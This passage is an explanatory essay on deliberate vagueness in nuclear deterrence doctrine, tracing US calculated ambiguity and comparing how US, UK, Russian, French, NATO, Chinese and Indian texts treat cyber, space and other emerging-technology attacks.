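# Deliberate vagueness in deterrence doctrine about emerging technology threats

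## Deterrence and the kinds of vague threat

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. A government can announce in advance that a particular act will bring a particular response, or it can be deliberately vague about which acts would bring retaliation, what the response would be, or how likely it is. Several nuclear-armed states are vague in this way about non-nuclear attacks. US officials shaped the practice in the 1990s with chemical and biological weapons in mind, and governments now use similar wording for newer dangers such as attacks on computer networks and satellites.

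A state can deter by punishment or by denial. Punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards. During the Cold War, for example, the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons first if a much larger Soviet army invaded Western Europe, as Mazzone recounts in *The Illogic of US Nuclear Declaratory Policy in Today's Strategic Environment* (2024). Denial means convincing the attacker that the attack would not succeed. Writers for the Royal Australian Navy (2025) trace this concept to the scholar Glenn Snyder in 1960. A current example is the "strong denial defense along the First Island Chain" in the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026, quoted in Eastern Mirror's *US defence strategy puts China, Indo-Pacific first*. The chain runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines.

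Deliberate vagueness applies mainly to deterrence by punishment. According to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), denial leaves little room for misreading what triggers it, because the defense takes effect when an invader meets it. Punishment comes later, so an attacker has to guess whether it will come at all. It also depends on attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study of denial strategies, lists complexity and poor transparency among the conditions that now weaken punishment, and adds that a state can demonstrate its defenses in an exercise more easily than it can convey a willingness to retaliate.

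### Public threats and public promises

A state's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when and how it would use its weapons, as distinct from its secret plans. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is an example.

Declaratory policy includes promises of restraint as well as threats. A negative security assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that do not have them, usually with exceptions. (A positive assurance is a nuclear power's promise to help a state that someone else threatens with nuclear weapons.) Non-nuclear states began asking for such promises in the 1960s, during negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT. They wanted something in return for agreeing never to acquire the weapons, according to *A Declaration by the President on Security Assurances* (1995), a White House text. The United States gave its first general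 assurance in 1978. In April 1995, shortly before a conference on extending the treaty, it repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear NPT member unless that state attacked the United States, its forces or its allies while acting together with a nuclear power.

France, Russia and the United Kingdom made similar promises with a similar exception, and China made one without the exception. In *More Than Words*, Bunn and du Preez describe these statements as part of what the nuclear powers gave in return for the treaty's indefinite extension. All of the nuclear powers except China said their assurances were not legally binding.

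The exception did not cover a non-nuclear state that attacked alone with nerve gas or anthrax. Read literally, the US assurance therefore protected such a state from nuclear retaliation.

### How calculated ambiguity began

US officials would not accept that reading, for reasons related to disarmament. The United States had destroyed its biological weapons in the 1970s, and in January 1993 it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliged members to destroy their chemical weapons as well. Many countries had kept the right to answer gas with gas under the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The new convention removed that right, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained in *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996). Supporters of a nuclear threat argued that, without the option to reply in kind, only such a threat would deter a hostile government strongly enough.

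On March 28, 1996, Defense Secretary William Perry addressed the problem in a prepared statement for the same committee's hearing on the convention. "For obvious reasons", he wrote, "we choose not to specify in detail" how the United States would respond to a chemical attack, but he promised that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating", repeating language from the 1991 Gulf War. Perry did not explain those reasons. His successor, William Cohen, came closer to explaining them in November 1998, when he told journalists that ambiguity kept a potential adversary "unsure of what our response would be". Both statements appear in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000), a critical study of the policy. By then, the policy of neither threatening nor ruling out nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack was known as calculated ambiguity,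 a term that James Baker, secretary of state during the Gulf War, coined to describe how the administration had dealt with Iraq.

Two weeks after Perry's statement, the policy publicly conflicted with a negative security assurance. On April 11, 1996, the United States signed a protocol to the Treaty of Pelindaba, which made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry and Robert Bell* (1996), Bell, a National Security Council official, told reporters that each signatory pledged not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any member of the zone. In his next sentence, he said that the protocol "will not limit options available to the United States" if a member attacked with weapons of mass destruction. No reporter asked him how the two statements fitted together.

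The Pentagon was meanwhile working on denial, and it could be specific about those plans. Kozaryn (1996) reported in *Rogue Regimes, Tools of Terror* that the Pentagon was doubling its investment in protective clothing for fiscal 1997, introducing a chemical detector with fewer false alarms, and preparing a new Patriot missile for 1999. Perry himself doubted that retaliation would frighten everyone, citing the poison gas attack in Tokyo as an example of how terrorists could strike and disappear.

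Cohen's reason for vagueness was strategic, but a government may also choose vague wording partly to avoid legal and diplomatic trouble, regardless of how it affects an adversary. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) quotes the chief legal officer of US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war. According to the officer, the United States has always avoided direct nuclear threats "because of the controversy associated with nuclear weapons", and has said instead that it would consider all available options.

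### Trigger, response and likelihood

A government that makes a threat can be vague about what act would trigger retaliation, how it would respond, or how likely it is to respond. These are separate choices, and US officials have made each of them.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration wrote that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to protect its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. It specified the weapon but not which circumstances would count as extreme. Mazzone argues that US decision-makers themselves will not know until they face a case.

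Perry's statement of March 1996 was nearly the reverse. He named the trigger, a chemical attack, and made a response sound certain, but did not say what it would be.

The United States leaves open whether it would act at all over Taiwan, although the trigger is understood to be a Chinese attack on the island. 2paragraphs' *Trump Says He Dodged Xi's China-Taiwan Question* (2026) quotes President Trump describing in May 2026 how he had handled a question on the subject from the Chinese president, Xi Jinping: "I said, 'I don't talk about it.'" This policy, called strategic ambiguity, is meant to restrain China through the possibility of US help for Taiwan, and also to restrain Taiwan from declaring independence by leaving that help in doubt.

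A simple condition shows where each kind of vagueness enters an attacker's calculation. Sagan writes that deterrence succeeds if the expected cost of punishment, multiplied by the estimated probability that it will come, exceeds the expected gain from the attack. With *C* for the cost, *p* for the probability and *G* for the gain:

*p × C > G*

Denial reduces the right-hand side, the gain that an attacker can expect, while vagueness affects the left. The attacker has to guess *C* when a government leaves its response open, and *p* when it leaves the likelihood of responding open. An open trigger also affects *p*, because the attacker must multiply the chance that the government will treat the act as a trigger by the chance that it will then retaliate. If the attacker puts each at one half, *p* is one quarter. All of these quantities are the attacker's estimates, which the defending government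 can influence but cannot set.

Real statements often leave more than one part open. Bell named a trigger, an attack with weapons of mass destruction, but a listener could not tell from his words what the United States would do or how likely it was to use nuclear weapons.

### Secrecy, bluff and disagreement

Calculated ambiguity, in which a state creates doubt about how it would use a known arsenal, is easy to confuse with secrecy about whether the arsenal exists. Israel is the usual example of such secrecy. It neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and its standard statement is that it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) nevertheless counts it among nine nuclear-armed states.

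A leader who bluffs has already decided not to carry out a threat but lets the other side believe that he might. In December 1990, before the Gulf War began, President George H. W. Bush privately ruled out nuclear retaliation against Iraq but left the matter open in public. Vague wording can conceal a decision of that kind, but it can also reflect the absence of any decision. Perkovich notes that leaders "may not be clear in their own minds" about what they intend. An adversary may hear the same sentence in both cases and cannot observe whether the leader has made a decision.

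The hardest kind of vague threat to recognize is one that comes from disagreement inside a government. In April 1996 Harold Smith, an assistant to the defense secretary, told reporters that the United States could destroy a suspected chemical weapons plant under construction at Tarhunah in Libya only with a nuclear weapon. Within two weeks the Pentagon's spokesman, Ken Bacon, said that there was "no consideration to using nuclear weapons" and that any suggestion of a preemptive nuclear strike on the plant was wrong. Schwartz (1998), in *Miscalculated Ambiguity*, describes the episode as an embarrassment that soon faded. But officials in Tripoli could easily have thought that the threat and the denial were planned together.

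Similar episodes have occurred since. In June 2017 the White House warned that Syria's military would "pay a heavy price" for another chemical attack. The announcement caught defense officials off guard, according to Axios' *Unpacking the WH warning on Syria's chemical weapons*. After meeting Xi in May 2026, Trump appeared to depart from established policy on Taiwan. The following month US diplomat Michael DeSombre confirmed that the policy still stood, as Sim reported in *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (2026).

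Repetition is one reasonable test of whether vagueness is deliberate, because officials who are vague on purpose tend to use the same formula across speakers and occasions. Perry said in the 1990s that the United States could respond devastatingly without nuclear weapons but "would not forswear that possibility". In February 1998, during another crisis with Iraq, the US embassy in Moscow denied any plan for nuclear use but added that "we do not rule out in advance any capability available to us". A State Department spokesperson read out a nearly identical text the next day. In 2002, under a different president and party, the department again refused to rule out any type of military response. That is a policy, even if the denial and the reservation are awkward to reconcile. The remarks about Tarhunah were not part of any such pattern.

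### Weapon, target or effect

A state that wants to describe its triggers can define them by the attacker's weapon, the target, or the effect of the attack. Perry's statement defined a trigger by weapon. President Bush's letter to Saddam Hussein in January 1991 used both weapon and target, warning against using chemical or biological arms and against destroying Kuwait's oil fields. A leader of Pakistan's nuclear program defined a trigger by effect alone when he told an Indian journalist during a crisis in 1986–87 that Pakistan "shall use the bomb if our existence is threatened".

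Defining a trigger by weapon is the most precise method for a nuclear explosion, but it works less well for chlorine. In May 2019 the United States threatened a swift response if Syria's government had used the gas in an attack on May 19. Al-Bab (2019), a website on Middle Eastern politics, pointed out that the alleged attack had injured four rebel fighters, which hardly justified airstrikes. It would also be difficult to prove, because chlorine is common in the environment, whereas sarin, a nerve agent, leaves distinctive traces. An attacker can thus cross the line with a small act that leaves poor evidence, while a conventional bombardment that kills hundreds does not cross it.

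New inventions make the problem worse, because any list of weapons goes out of date. To prevent this, the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a definition that covers "all known, unknown and future toxic chemicals", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Since it cannot name them all, it counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for farming, medicine, industry or another permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This suits a treaty with inspectors, who can visit a factory and compare its stocks with its business, but a president deciding whether to answer an attack has less time and usually worse information.

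None of these statements was written with the following hypothetical case in mind. Malicious software shuts down a country's power grid in January. Engineers need two weeks to restore it, and thousands of people die, some of cold at home and others in hospitals whose generators run out of fuel.

If the country has defined its triggers by weapon and listed only nuclear, chemical and biological arms, the cyberattack does not qualify, though it has killed far more people than most uses of chlorine. The government could add malicious software to the list, but it would then be threatening its gravest response to a class of tool that criminals use for extortion and intelligence services use for spying. Even a careful examination of the code might not show whether an intruder meant to watch a network or shut it down, because the same access may allow both.

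Defining the trigger by target works better at first, because the government can declare the power grid off limits and this attack plainly hits it. But the same definition also covers an intrusion that blacks out one town for an hour. If the grid supplies military bases as well as homes, an enemy at war will regard parts of it as a legitimate target. A published list of protected targets also invites attention to whatever it omits, such as water treatment or the banks.

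Defining the threat by an effect, such as thousands of deaths, captures what makes an attack terrible. This definition excludes spying and a one-hour blackout, and it applies whether the attacker used software, explosives or something not yet built. It also partly answers an objection about proportion. Carnegie Council's *Rejecting the Threat of a Nuclear Response to Chemical Weapons Attack* argues that strategic nuclear retaliation would be disproportionate because chemical agents are far less deadly than nuclear weapons. A government that ties its threat to a high level of harm is less exposed to that criticism than one that ties it to a category of weapon.

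These advantages explain why new technologies push governments towards doctrines that threaten a response to an attack's effects rather than to the type of weapon used. A government can judge most of the likely damage from knowing that a weapon is nuclear, but it learns very little from knowing that a weapon is software, since the same tool can cause a nuisance or a catastrophe depending on where it runs and for how long. It also cannot infer much about intent from the type of technology when that technology has ordinary civilian uses.

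Neither side knows beforehand how many people a cyberattack on a power grid will kill. On the first night of the blackout, almost nobody has died. The eventual toll depends on the weather, the fuel in hospital basements and how quickly engineers work, and the attacker could have predicted little of this when releasing the software. The government under attack faces the same uncertainty if it has to decide on a response within days. Even the final figure would be a statistical estimate that anyone with a motive could dispute, because cold weather also kills people in an ordinary winter.

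The government also cannot easily fix the threshold in advance. If it announces that a thousand deaths would bring retaliation, an attacker may conclude that nine hundred would not. Saying "mass casualties" instead avoids that problem but leaves the threshold vague. Some of the vagueness in an effect-based threat would therefore remain even if every official involved wanted to be clear. The US term "non-nuclear strategic attack" is vague in this way. It refers to an attack without nuclear weapons whose effects are grave enough that the United States might consider a nuclear response, and officials may be able to judge whether the effects are that grave only after they have seen the damage.

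## What national doctrines leave undefined

US policy on non-nuclear attacks rests on a few sentences that successive administrations have reworded. The Biden administration said it would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", a phrase that had appeared in the Obama administration's Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010. Neither administration defined the phrase, but the Obama administration narrowed the set of countries it could apply to by promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear member of the NPT that was keeping its non-proliferation obligations. The promise ended calculated ambiguity for those countries, because it held even if they attacked with nerve gas or anthrax, in which case the administration threatened a devastating conventional response.

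The administration's one reservation was the right to adjust the promise if the biological threat grew, since biotechnology was advancing quickly and a biological attack could be catastrophic. The promise did not cover nuclear-armed states such as Russia and China, or states in breach of their obligations. For them, the administration left open a "narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might still deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack, but it did not list those contingencies.

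### The two sentences of 2018

The first Trump administration kept both the phrase and the promise in the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) but inserted two sentences between them. One reads: "Extreme circumstances could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." The other gives as examples attacks on civilians or infrastructure in the United States or in an allied or partner country, and attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that warn of an attack and assess it.

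All of these examples are targets. The sentences do not mention malicious software, anti-satellite weapons or any other means of attack, so they would cover a weapon invented after 2018 if someone used it against a listed target. An adversary planning to blind US early-warning satellites could also learn from the new text, but not from the 2010 review, that Washington had put those satellites on a list.

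The list is less informative about civilian targets. "Infrastructure" covers both a hydroelectric dam and a mobile phone mast, and the department did not say how much damage to either would make an attack "significant" or "strategic". A "partner" is a friendly country without a defense treaty, but the department did not say which countries it meant. The list is also "not limited to" the examples given, so an attack on something else could qualify. The department used the word "could", so even an attack on a listed target might not count as an extreme circumstance. If it did count, the United States had committed only to consider using nuclear weapons.

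The department acknowledged on the following page that this vagueness was intentional, writing that US policy was to "retain some ambiguity" about the precise circumstances that might lead to a nuclear response.

The 2018 review also widened the reservation attached to the US assurance to non-nuclear states. In 2010 the United States could adjust that assurance because of biological weapons. From 2018 it could do so because of the "evolution and proliferation of non-nuclear strategic attack technologies", another category that the department did not define. An earlier chapter of the review suggests why. It describes two technological developments that would change US policy: a breakthrough that left US nuclear forces or their command systems highly vulnerable, and the spread of highly lethal biological weapons. The department called such developments unpredictable but thought it "near certain"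 that there would be surprises of some kind. A government that expects surprises has a practical reason to avoid a closed list, apart from any wish to keep adversaries guessing.

### Whether the policy had changed

A draft of the Nuclear Posture Review leaked in mid-January 2018, and critics concluded that the United States would now threaten nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that this was "actually not supported by the document". He said that the language was what the government had used in 2010 and that "all we did is add one sentence". The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis quotes these remarks in *“WannaCry” About Trump’s Nuclear Posture Review?* and points out that there were two new sentences.

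Officials repeated the argument when they presented the final version in February. In the Department of Defense's *News Briefing on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan said that the review "clarifies long-standing policy" and that doing so lowered the risk of anyone using nuclear weapons. Michael Gordon of the *Wall Street Journal* then asked whether the Pentagon had meant to send the message everyone was hearing, that a cyberattack on the population or infrastructure could bring a nuclear response.

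John Rood, the under secretary of defense for policy, did not say yes or no. He called the policy constant and said the context of any attack would matter a great deal. If a non-nuclear attack was strategic and substantially harmed infrastructure and people, he said, the government would weigh that context in choosing a response, "perhaps to include nuclear weapons". Rood left open a nuclear response, which Selva had come close to ruling out. Rood's answer fits the text better, because an attack on infrastructure can qualify regardless of the means used.

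The officials' claim of continuity had some merit. The United States had never promised Russia or China that it would answer a devastating non-nuclear attack with conventional weapons alone, and the 2010 review had explicitly kept some nuclear options against them. In principle, then, about the same range of attacks by a nuclear-armed state might have brought nuclear retaliation before 2018 as after.

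But the public wording did change. Lewis notes that earlier officials had hinted at nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks only through euphemisms, such as keeping "all options" on the table. The 2018 review created a category for non-nuclear attacks and named targets within it, and he feared that officials would gradually add to it until "extreme circumstances" covered fairly ordinary events. He also found that the administration had deleted a statement from the leaked draft. The draft said that the president would have a range of limited options to deter Russian strategic attacks, and that Russia might now direct such attacks at US nuclear command, control and communications "in space and cyber space". The final version omitted the second point, and Lewis thought this hid the meaning without changing it.

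### The 2022 text and the unpublished review of 2026

The category did not keep growing in the next official text, as Lewis had feared it would. In October 2022 the Biden administration dropped the list of targets and returned to the 2010 formula of a narrow range of contingencies, which it now described as attacks with "strategic effect" on the United States, its allies or its partners. It also repeated the promise to non-nuclear NPT members without the 2018 reservation about new technologies.

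The 2022 review kept the category of non-nuclear strategic attack. The administration had considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, or declaring that their sole purpose was to deter or answer nuclear attacks. It rejected both because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a strategic scale. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, treats the 2018 and 2022 reviews as alike on the main point, that the United States might use nuclear weapons first in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack.

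The second Trump administration has not issued a Nuclear Posture Review, and its January 2026 National Defense Strategy contains little about nuclear weapons. *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a pledge to adapt US forces with attention to "deterrence and escalation management" and a vow that the country would never be vulnerable to nuclear blackmail. Neither passage specifies what would trigger a US response.

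At a hearing on March 3, 2026, Senator Deb Fischer asked Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, whether he planned a posture review. Colby replied that he did not plan a formal one, that the declaratory policy "from the first Trump term was very good", and that the Pentagon would instead examine nuclear problems more deeply at the classified level (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive an Update on the National Defense Strategy*, 2026). *Trump's Nuclear Review* (Edelman, Creedon and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by former Pentagon officials, calls the result a "close hold mini review".

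Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, described parts of this nuclear strategy review on August 5. The review covers the guidance that tells commanders how to plan for nuclear use, and is expected to favor smaller, shorter-range weapons for a regional war. As reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Colby said the Pentagon would not release the review to the public, and Correll said US declaratory policy had not changed. According to Liang, the law requires the executive branch to send Congress a summary of changes to the guidance 60 days before they take effect.

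By late November the administration had published no new declaratory text, and the debate had turned to the weapons themselves. Wilkins (2026), in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, reported that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley had urged Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "to drop these plans immediately".

This leaves some doubt about which wording now states US policy. The 2022 review is the latest formal text, so an unchanged policy should mean the Biden administration's wording, but Colby praised the 2018 wording. Both versions say that a non-nuclear attack could lead to nuclear use, but they differ on whether Washington names early-warning systems and civilian infrastructure as triggers, and on whether it reserves the right to adjust its promise to non-nuclear states as technology changes. Colby's and Correll's statements do not show whether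 the promise still carries that reservation.

The review may also add uncertainty about the means of retaliation, which an opponent could face even if every trigger were public. Correll told reporters that a greater variety of launchers would create "ambiguity" for an opponent about which weapons were in its region. Liang observes that the two officials also said little about whether the additional weapons were meant for starting a nuclear conflict or responding to one.

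### Britain's right to review a promise

The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* included a negative security assurance, a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear member of the NPT, except one in material breach of its non-proliferation obligations. The government reserved the right to "review this assurance" if made necessary by the future threat from weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological weapons, "or emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact".

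The reference to emerging technologies was new in 2021. In its 2010 and 2015 defence reviews, the government had tied the same right to chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It had also said that no state developing them posed a direct threat to Britain at the time, but it left out this reassurance in 2021.

British newspapers reported in March 2021 that Britain might now answer a cyberattack with Trident, its submarine-launched nuclear missile. The government's wording gives that reading some support. It sets a test of impact instead of listing technologies, and it does not exclude software, so a cyberattack that caused a long winter blackout could conceivably qualify. But the wording places the new technologies beside weapons of mass destruction and requires a comparable impact, which no known cyberattack has had. Hacking was also hardly an emerging technology in 2021,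 and the government had been open about its own offensive cyber operations for years, so it could have named cyberattacks if it had wanted to.

The better reading is the more cautious one, that the clause could cover a cyberattack with mass casualties but does not cover cyberattacks as a class. By the same test, it could also cover an engineered disease or a future use of artificial intelligence. The government later added a note to its web page saying that the Integrated Review had "generated some misconceptions" about the deterrent and directing readers to a set of answers.

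Both sides of this argument can easily overstate the clause, which reserves a right to review the assurance and is therefore weaker than a threat. Before Britain could threaten a non-nuclear state under it, the government would have to decide that a technology had become dangerous enough, review the assurance, and then withdraw or narrow it. But the government set out no procedure or notice period, so it could in theory complete all of these steps in the days after an attack.

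The clause also has no bearing on Russia, China and North Korea, the states most often associated with serious cyberattacks on Britain. They have nuclear weapons, so the assurance does not protect them and Britain does not need to review it before threatening them. They fall under a broader statement that Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defense of its NATO allies. Britain is "deliberately ambiguous" about when, how and at what scale it would use them. A catastrophic cyberattack by Russia might count as such a circumstance, but it might equally have done so before 2021.

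In the same document, the government, already vague about when it would use its weapons, became vague about how many it has. It raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, after earlier planning to reduce it to 180, and stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile and its deployed warheads and missiles. It argued that this vagueness complicates the calculations of potential aggressors and reduces the risk that a state seeking a first-strike advantage would use nuclear weapons.

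The UK government reconfirmed its position on deterrence in 2023. After the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, it issued *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a guide for members of Parliament that repeats the language about extreme circumstances and deliberate ambiguity. The guide omits the whole assurance, including the clause on emerging technologies, but Britain has not announced that it is abandoning the assurance. The guide is also a summary and, in its own words, "not a comprehensive statement" of policy. The omission is therefore poor evidence that ministers have dropped the clause, and the 2021 wording remains the best indication of their position.

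### Russia's longer list

Russia is more specific. In June 2020 President Vladimir Putin approved a public document called the *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence*, which set out four conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons:

- reliable information that ballistic missiles had been launched at Russia or its allies;
- the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies;
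- enemy action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces;
- conventional aggression that put the very existence of the state in jeopardy.

The condition about critical sites matters most for new technology. It resembles the 2018 American language on command and control, but the Russian wording is broader than some English translations suggest. Translators have often used "attack" for *vozdeystviye*, which means any action on a thing or influence over it. The condition can therefore cover a cyber intrusion or satellite jamming as well as a missile strike. An adversary cannot tell from it which sites are critical or how much disruption Russia would tolerate. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian strategic bombers in June 2025 raised the question of whether such an operation met the condition.

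Putin approved a revised text on November 19, 2024, two days after news broke that the United States had allowed Ukraine to fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. The condition about critical sites stayed almost the same, but the one on conventional aggression became looser. It now applies to aggression that creates a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus, which a state can face without being close to collapse. The text also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part in it or supports it, which plainly fits Moscow's view of Ukraine and its Western backers.

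Under a fifth condition, Russia might use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones, hypersonic weapons or other flying vehicles have taken off in a massive attack and are crossing its border. In 2020 the condition on launches covered only ballistic missiles. The drones do not have to carry nuclear warheads, and the document does not say how many would make an attack massive. Some weeks before Putin signed the text, Russia reported shooting down more than 150 Ukrainian drones in a single night.

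Russia, unlike Britain, lists in some detail the conditions under which it could use nuclear weapons, but the list does not settle when it would. If a condition is met, Russia may use them but does not have to, and the president decides. Both versions of the doctrine also list, as a principle of deterrence, keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of a nuclear response.

### France's vital interests

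France would use nuclear weapons only to defend its "vital interests", which official documents describe as protected against aggression by any state, in whatever form it comes. This threshold depends on what an attack would endanger, so it covers future technologies without mentioning any of them. Presidents have said that vital interests include the country's territory, people and sovereignty, but no French government has published a full definition.

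Several French presidents have used speeches to shift the limits of what France counts as its vital interests. In January 2006 Jacques Chirac warned that leaders who used terrorism against France, or who considered using weapons of mass destruction, would face a response that might not be conventional. He also suggested that strategic supplies and the defense of allies could count as vital. In February 2020 Emmanuel Macron said that France's vital interests now had a European dimension, but he did not specify which countries or what kinds of attack he meant.

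Macron was briefly more specific in October 2022. He said in a television interview that France's interests were clearly defined and that a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine or the surrounding region would not directly affect them. The remark was unusual because he had named an attack that would not trigger a French nuclear response, and critics complained that he had told Moscow too much.

In his latest major speech on deterrence, at the Île Longue submarine base on March 2, 2026, Macron returned to the traditional approach. He announced that France would increase its number of warheads and, like Britain, stop publishing the total. He offered European partners a larger role in French deterrence, but said France alone would continue to define its vital interests and decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

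French doctrine is clearer about how France would respond than about what would trigger a response. In his 2020 speech, Macron described a single nuclear warning that France could deliver to an aggressor to restore deterrence. If the warning failed, France could inflict unacceptable damage on the aggressor's centers of power.

### NATO decides case by case

NATO has also extended its collective defense commitment to new technologies, but this is not a commitment to use nuclear weapons. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which may include force or may be much more limited.

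NATO leaders agreed at their Wales summit in September 2014 that a cyberattack could lead to Article 5, and that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, would decide case by case. In 2016 they said the Council could also invoke Article 5 over hybrid warfare, the use of sabotage, disinformation, covert force and similar methods to avoid open war. In June 2021 they added attacks to, from or within space, and agreed that a series of significant cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. The alliance's 2022 Strategic Concept, its main policy document, brings these positions together.

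The leaders thus named the technologies but not the level of harm at which they would invoke Article 5. An attacker knows that a cyber operation can qualify, but not how many operations the allies would add together or over what period. This vagueness comes partly from how NATO works. The Council decides by consensus, so no official can say in advance what all of its members would accept. The Council has also used this flexibility before, when it invoked Article 5 for the first time after hijackers flew airliners into buildings on September 11, 2001, a method of attack that no NATO document had listed.

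NATO's Strategic Concept does not connect cyber, space or hybrid attacks to nuclear weapons. It calls the circumstances in which the alliance might have to use nuclear weapons "extremely remote" but does not describe them.

### China and India as contrasts

China's policy is the simplest on paper. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances, and it repeated the pledge in an arms control white paper in November 2025. Taken literally, the pledge rules out nuclear retaliation for any cyberattack, drone swarm or engineered disease, however many people it killed. The pledge does not specify the size or timing of a response to a nuclear attack.

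Foreign analysts doubt that China would keep its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first if conventional missiles or a cyberattack began to destroy its nuclear forces. Chinese leaders might treat such an attack as the start of a nuclear war, and some Chinese military writers have discussed whether the pledge should include an exception for this case. The government has not announced one. Outside observers therefore disagree more about whether China would keep the pledge than about what its text means.

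In January 2003, India's government said that it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere, and that this retaliation would be massive. As an exception, it reserved the option of a nuclear response to a "major attack" with biological or chemical weapons, but did not commit to one or define "major". It has not extended this exception in any published doctrine to cyberattacks, space weapons or future technologies.

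### The texts side by side

| State or alliance | Document and date | Triggers named | Technologies mentioned | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, April 2010 | "Extreme circumstances" affecting vital interests | Conventional, chemical and biological weapons; promise adjustable for biological threats only | Which circumstances are extreme; which contingencies remain for states outside the promise |
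| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, February 2018 | Significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, for example on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, command or warning systems | "Non-nuclear strategic attack technologies" as a class | The level of damage; targets not on the list; the response |
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Attacks with "strategic effect" | Rivals' non-nuclear capabilities in general | Which targets and effects count |
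| United States | Nuclear strategy review, 2026 (unpublished) | None published; officials say that policy is unchanged | None published | Whether the 2018 or the 2022 wording applies |
| United Kingdom | Integrated Review, March 2021 | "Extreme circumstances of self-defence", including defense of NATO allies | Chemical and biological weapons and "emerging technologies", as grounds for reviewing the assurance | When, how and at what scale Britain would act; which technologies have a comparable impact |
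| Russia | Basic Principles, June 2020 | Ballistic missile launch; weapons of mass destruction; action against sites vital to nuclear forces; conventional threat to the state's existence | Ballistic missiles | Which sites are critical; scale, time and place of the response |
| Russia | Basic Principles, November 2024 | As in 2020, but with a looser conventional condition, Belarus included, and massive air or missile attack added | Aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic weapons added | What counts as massive; what counts as a critical threat to sovereignty |
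| France | Presidential speeches, February 2020 and March 2026 | Aggression against vital interests | None needed: any form of aggression can qualify | The limits of vital interests, including their European dimension |
| NATO | Strategic Concept, June 2022 | Cyber, space or hybrid attacks that amount to an armed attack (for collective defense, not nuclear use) | Cyber and space operations | How much harm is enough; how attacks add up; what each ally would do |
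| China | Pledge of 1964, repeated November 2025 | Nuclear attack only | Nuclear weapons | Size and timing of retaliation; whether the pledge would survive non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces |
| India | Government statement, January 2003 | Nuclear attack; major biological or chemical attack | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | What makes an attack major; whether India would use the option |

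## The argument that vagueness deters more than a clear line

Governments that leave their triggers undefined usually give only a short reason. Cohen wanted adversaries to be unsure of the American response, and the British government argues that vagueness complicates an aggressor's calculations. Neither explained why an unsure adversary would attack less. The full argument needs four premises:

1. A clear line invites attacks just short of it.
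2. If an adversary does not know where the line is, every attack carries some risk of retaliation.
3. An adversary that could suffer grave losses will avoid that risk.
4. No list of triggers could anticipate weapons that nobody has invented yet.

If all four are true, a government with an unstated line deters small attacks as well as large ones, and does not have to rewrite its doctrine for each new technology. Most of the relevant research concerns islands, borders and alliances, so how well it applies here depends partly on how closely attacks on satellites or computer networks resemble those cases.

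### How attackers approach a line

There is good historical evidence that attackers stop just short of clear lines. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) uses declassified documents to study the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. It found that governments in both crises looked for ways to take as much as possible without crossing their opponent's red line and openly firing on the opponent.

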